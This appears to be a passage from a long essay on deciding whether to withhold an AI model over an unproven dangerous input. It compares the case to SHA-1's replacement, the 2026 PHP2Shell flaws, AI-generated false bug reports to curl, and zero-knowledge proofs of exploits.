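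The way the government acted made these suspicions hard to settle. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed the powers behind it for publicly accessible AI systems. Other departments did not formally review the order, and Kessler told the House committee that this type of letter did not require such a review. He pointed to an executive order from early June as the framework for future releases. Under it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its public release, and Kessler said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't volunteer.

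## Decisions made in computer security before an attack was shown

People who run computer systems have faced decisions like the one over Fable 5 for decades, because they often hear that a weakness exists before anyone shows them an attack. Some have replaced a standard used worldwide because of a mathematical argument. Others have received so many false warnings that they stopped paying for true ones.

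### Replacing SHA-1 before anyone had a collision

SHA-1 is a hash function, like the one in the earlier fingerprint example, but its fingerprints are 160 bits long. Software often uses a file's fingerprint in place of the file itself. For example, when someone signs a contract digitally, the software signs the contract's fingerprint. If two contracts have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Cryptographers call two files with the same fingerprint a collision.

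Collisions are certain to exist, as in that example, but this was no reason to avoid SHA-1 when it came out in 1995.

Their existence does make it hard to define a secure hash function. The natural definition is that no fast program can find a collision. But Rogaway (2006) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that every hash function fails this test, because a very short program could contain two colliding files and print them. That program exists even if no one can write it down, and users are safe only because no one knows which two files to put in it.

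Theorists usually avoid this problem by studying a large family of hash functions and picking one at random, so that no short program can contain collisions for all of them. SHA-1 is a single fixed function, so theorems about families don't strictly apply to it. Rogaway proposes stating theorems as explicit procedures instead, such as one that turns any method of forging a signature into a collision. Anyone who knew how to forge signatures would then know how to find a collision, so as long as nobody can find a collision, nobody can forge signatures. Because the theorem is about what people can do, it doesn't matter that a collision-finding program exists if nobody can write it.

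The useful question about SHA-1 was how much work it takes to find a collision. Simply trying different files until two have the same hash takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves hash functions for US government use. When researchers announced in August 2004 that they could break several older ones, NIST (2004) issued a statement on the continued security of SHA-1. Early the next year William Burr, a NIST official, told a federal working group that SHA-1 was "not broken", according to FCW's *Hashing out encryption* (2005). He still thought it prudent to phase out SHA-1 by 2010 because computers were getting faster.

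Later in 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published a method that would find a collision in about 2⁶⁹ steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than trial and error. They had no collision to show, because 2⁶⁹ steps was still an enormous amount of computing. But if the cost of computing halves every 18 months, that saving brings the first affordable attack forward by about 16 years.

NIST held a workshop that autumn, and its *HashWshop 2005 Report* names this research as the catalyst. The policy that followed, NIST's *secure hashing* (2006), told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures and time stamps "as soon as practical", and to use the newer SHA-2 family for them after 2010. Agencies could still use SHA-1 to generate random numbers, derive keys and authenticate messages with a secret key, since these uses don't depend on collisions being hard to find.

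Burr had already planned the 2010 deadline for SHA-1 before the attack came out, so SHA-1 is a less clear example than it seems of an overseer acting on an argument alone. The attack made the change more urgent for signatures and started a search for new hash functions, but it did not bring the final date forward.

The deadline then slipped. *Security Considerations for the SHA-0 and SHA-1 Message-Digest Algorithms*, published by the internet standards body IETF, reports that NIST recommended against new SHA-1 signatures after 2010 but barred federal agencies from making them only after 2013. Many organisations kept using SHA-1 even after that. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* found in early 2014 that more than 92% of the security certificates issued so far that year relied on SHA-1, and that NIST itself was still using it.

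In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first SHA-1 collision, a pair of PDF files. NIST traced their work back to the 2005 paper and advised anyone still using SHA-1 to move to a newer function as soon as possible, much the same advice it had been giving for eleven years. The two PDFs didn't help repair SHA-1, because an attacker could still make other pairs if that one were blocked.

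NIST could act without a collision because any cryptographer could check the 2005 argument and SHA-2 was available as a replacement. An overseer who hears that an AI model has a dangerous input usually has neither advantage. The argument may be too long to check, and the replacement model may have dangerous inputs of its own.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. In October 2026, news spread that PHP had two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in.

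A PHP developer working on the results of a 2024 security audit noticed signs of an underlying vulnerability, according to *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, an article in the Japanese technology publication @IT. Nobody had confirmed a way to attack it, so clearer problems took priority. Each proposed fix also had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team could not agree on one.

On 11 August 2026, the security company Calif reported that an attacker could use the problem to run code on a server. OpenAI independently pointed to the same cause that day. The repair then became the top priority, and it came out 71 days later.

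In 2024 the developers knew which part of the code was weak but not whether an attacker could exploit it, which is roughly the opposite of an existence verdict. They could have repaired it without a working attack. The attack mattered mainly because it ended the argument about priorities. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, has since called the delay a structural failure and is changing its rules so that a majority vote can settle such disagreements.

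Most website operators, by contrast, first heard of the flaws through a leak. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that one early source was a consultant who posted on the forum Hacker News to alert other PHP users. It says the consultant's contact had said there was no embargo. *PHP2Shell*, by the web-traffic filtering company Fastly, gives the times, drawing on the PHP Foundation's account.

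| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online, with no technical details and a wrong severity score |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it forward a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it, but copies circulate |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
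| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases fixed versions early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the official fixes |

For about 23 hours, operators knew or suspected that their servers had a serious flaw, but most had no official fix to install. They could switch their sites off, limit access, or change settings to block some possible routes of attack, but they had no way to test whether their servers were vulnerable or confirm that a change of settings had worked.

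Many organisations chose to take sites down after the leak, including French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists 32 British government services, several BBC pages and many of Wikimedia's supporting services among those that went offline or limited access. Some of these shutdowns continued after the fix came out, while staff installed it. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site that carried its guidance on the flaws, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

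Whether to switch off depended on the site. If a break-in costs an operator 200 times as much as a day offline, switching off is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day is above 0.5%. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes economic forecasts, could go offline for a day at little cost, and was back online on 22 October. The telecoms company Orange suspended sites and apps across dozens of countries, which must have cost it far more.

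The most dangerous hours came after the fix was released. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. An operator who stayed online until 14:00 and patched within minutes therefore faced far fewer attempts than one who patched that evening. Staying online before the release still carried some risk, since Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt on 17 October, three days before operators heard anything.

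By mid-November, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes a serious one, in which an intruder got into a network affiliated with the US government and then tried to get its users' passwords.

In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The servers that nobody patched are a better test of this than the low number of break-ins overall, which could mean that the shutdowns and patches worked. The flaws had exposed over 50 million servers, and more than half of them were still unpatched on 19 November, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). If the attack had been easy to carry out against ordinary websites, attackers would probably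 have taken over a great many of these servers by then. The low number of known break-ins therefore suggests that the danger to a typical site was smaller than operators feared. But some servers that look unpatched have had the fix added without a change of version number. Some break-ins may also still be unknown, because an attacker could read passwords from a server's memory without leaving a malicious file behind.

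A short shutdown was easy to defend on 20 October, even if the danger was smaller than it looked, because the PHP project had confirmed the warning and operators knew when the fix was due. An overseer who withholds a model after a debate has a less reliable warning and no fix on the way, so there is no obvious day to switch the model back on.

### False reports to the curl project

The PHP warning was true, but the maintainers of curl, a free file-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices, have received false ones. In April 2019 the project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. According to The Stack, about 87 flaws were confirmed and over $100,000 was paid out, or more than $1,100 per flaw.

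AI then made it easy to write a convincing report. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads the project, described the results in his talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Some reports named functions that do not exist, and others raised the alarm over ordinary functions found in many safe programs. Many of the reports were long and elaborate, and the maintainers had to check each by hand. By the end, fewer than one in twenty was useful.

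If one report in twenty is right and each takes three hours to check, the maintainers spend 60 hours for each real flaw. The sender may spend only a few minutes with a chatbot. A one-in-twenty chance at an average reward is worth over $50, so even someone who knows that a report is probably wrong has a reason to send it.

Stenberg tried to discourage such people before he gave up on the rewards. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he added a form asking people submitting reports whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The penalties for false claims discussed earlier have the same weakness as bans, because they deter only people who will still be around to be penalized.

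The project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026. Stenberg complained in a blog post, quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, about people reporting flaws who "try too hard to twist whatever they find into something horribly bad". People can still report flaws, but they won't be paid, and the project now warns that it will ban and ridicule anyone who wastes its time.

Other projects have also received many invalid reports. ITPro reports that Google paused its own bounty for open-source software because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. PHP's security team published 15 flaws between July and October 2026, and had to deal with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

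These are the nearest real examples of a claimant who gains from a claim that others find hard to refute. Curl's maintainers could keep distributing curl while they checked the reports, but they shut down the reward scheme, which removed a reason for honest people to look for flaws. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. An AI overseer who faces a stream of false alarms may likewise start ignoring the debates, including those that reach a true verdict.

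One remedy is to require a working demonstration. A short test that crashes the program is often enough to show that something is wrong, so the reporter does not need to build a full attack. A maintainer can run the test in minutes, and a report about a function that does not exist fails immediately. This requirement shifts the burden of checking to the person making the claim, as does the rule of ignoring claims made without an example.

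An engineer paid by the PHP Foundation to look for flaws in other people's PHP projects works in much this way. The foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes using automated tools to find possible flaws, then focusing on tests that reproduce them and letting each project's maintainers decide whether the problem is a security flaw, an ordinary bug or nothing at all. Nearly all of the maintainers were supportive. They were volunteers too, so the form of the report probably explains some of the difference, but the engineer was also a trusted colleague who wasn't seeking a reward.

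The 2024 PHP problem is the best argument against a strict rule of discarding every report that doesn't demonstrate an attack. The programmer who noticed the problem had no attack to show, so a project with that rule would have discarded a true warning about a critical flaw. A project could instead pay only for demonstrated flaws but still read short reports that point to a specific piece of code. Maintainers can check a short report quickly even without a demonstration, whereas a long one that names no particular flaw can take them a day.

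A demonstration can also be dangerous because it can reveal how an attack is done. Calif made a video to show that its attack worked, and once the video was out, people began using it to figure out the method. Anyone who asks for a demonstration of a software flaw or a dangerous prompt has to be able to keep it secret until the repair is ready.

### Proving that an attack exists without revealing it

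A security researcher who reports a flaw only to the company that makes the software risks having it ignored, but telling the public also informs attackers. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone of a claim and reveals nothing else, so the researcher can use one to warn the public without disclosing the attack.

Two research teams showed in the early 2020s that this is possible for real software. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues produced such proofs for programs that run on a small processor common in embedded devices, using puzzles from an online hacking game. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues built a tool called Cheesecloth and used it on known flaws in large programs, including Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. In outline, the method works like this:

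1. The researcher and the recipient agree on the exact version of the program, and on what counts as a failure, such as the program reading memory it should not touch.
2. The researcher runs the program on the secret input and records every step.
3. A tool turns the statement "this is a genuine run of this program, and it ends in that failure" into a very large formula.
4. The researcher proves, in zero knowledge, that they have a record that satisfies the formula.

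Someone without a working input has almost no chance of passing the last step, so such a proof would have stopped the false reports sent to curl. Curl's maintainers would gain little from it, though, because they need to see a flaw to fix it and can ask for the test.

A customer who gets only the proof can switch to another product or disconnect the affected machines, and the company can agree to buy the details without fear of paying for nothing. But the company cannot use the proof to write a fix, block the attack, or check its records to see whether someone has already used the attack. The proof also covers only the version and the failure that the two sides agreed on. An attacker may be unable to reach a flaw on a customer's network even if it appears on a test machine.

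Both teams worked with old flaws or puzzles, so they showed that the proofs are practical but not how a company would respond to a proof about a flaw it had never seen.

A researcher must have the input to give such a proof, so the recipient learns that at least one person has found it and could sell it, leak it or hand it over. A judge who accepts a general argument that a dangerous input exists doesn't learn whether anyone has found one. The release decision described earlier depended on the chance that someone finds the input, so a proof of this sort is much stronger grounds for withholding a model than a debate verdict is.

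Knowing that someone has found a flaw also gives the recipient more reason to search for it. Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same PHP problem on the same day, so if one team has found a flaw, another with similar tools may well find it too. That is encouraging for a company trying to repair its software, but attackers with the same tools may also find the flaw.

Using the method on an AI model would be harder. A formula can define exactly what it means for a program to read memory it should not touch, but deciding whether a model gives dangerous help usually takes a person's judgement. The formula would also have to cover the model's whole calculation, which for a large model takes billions of arithmetic steps for each word it produces.
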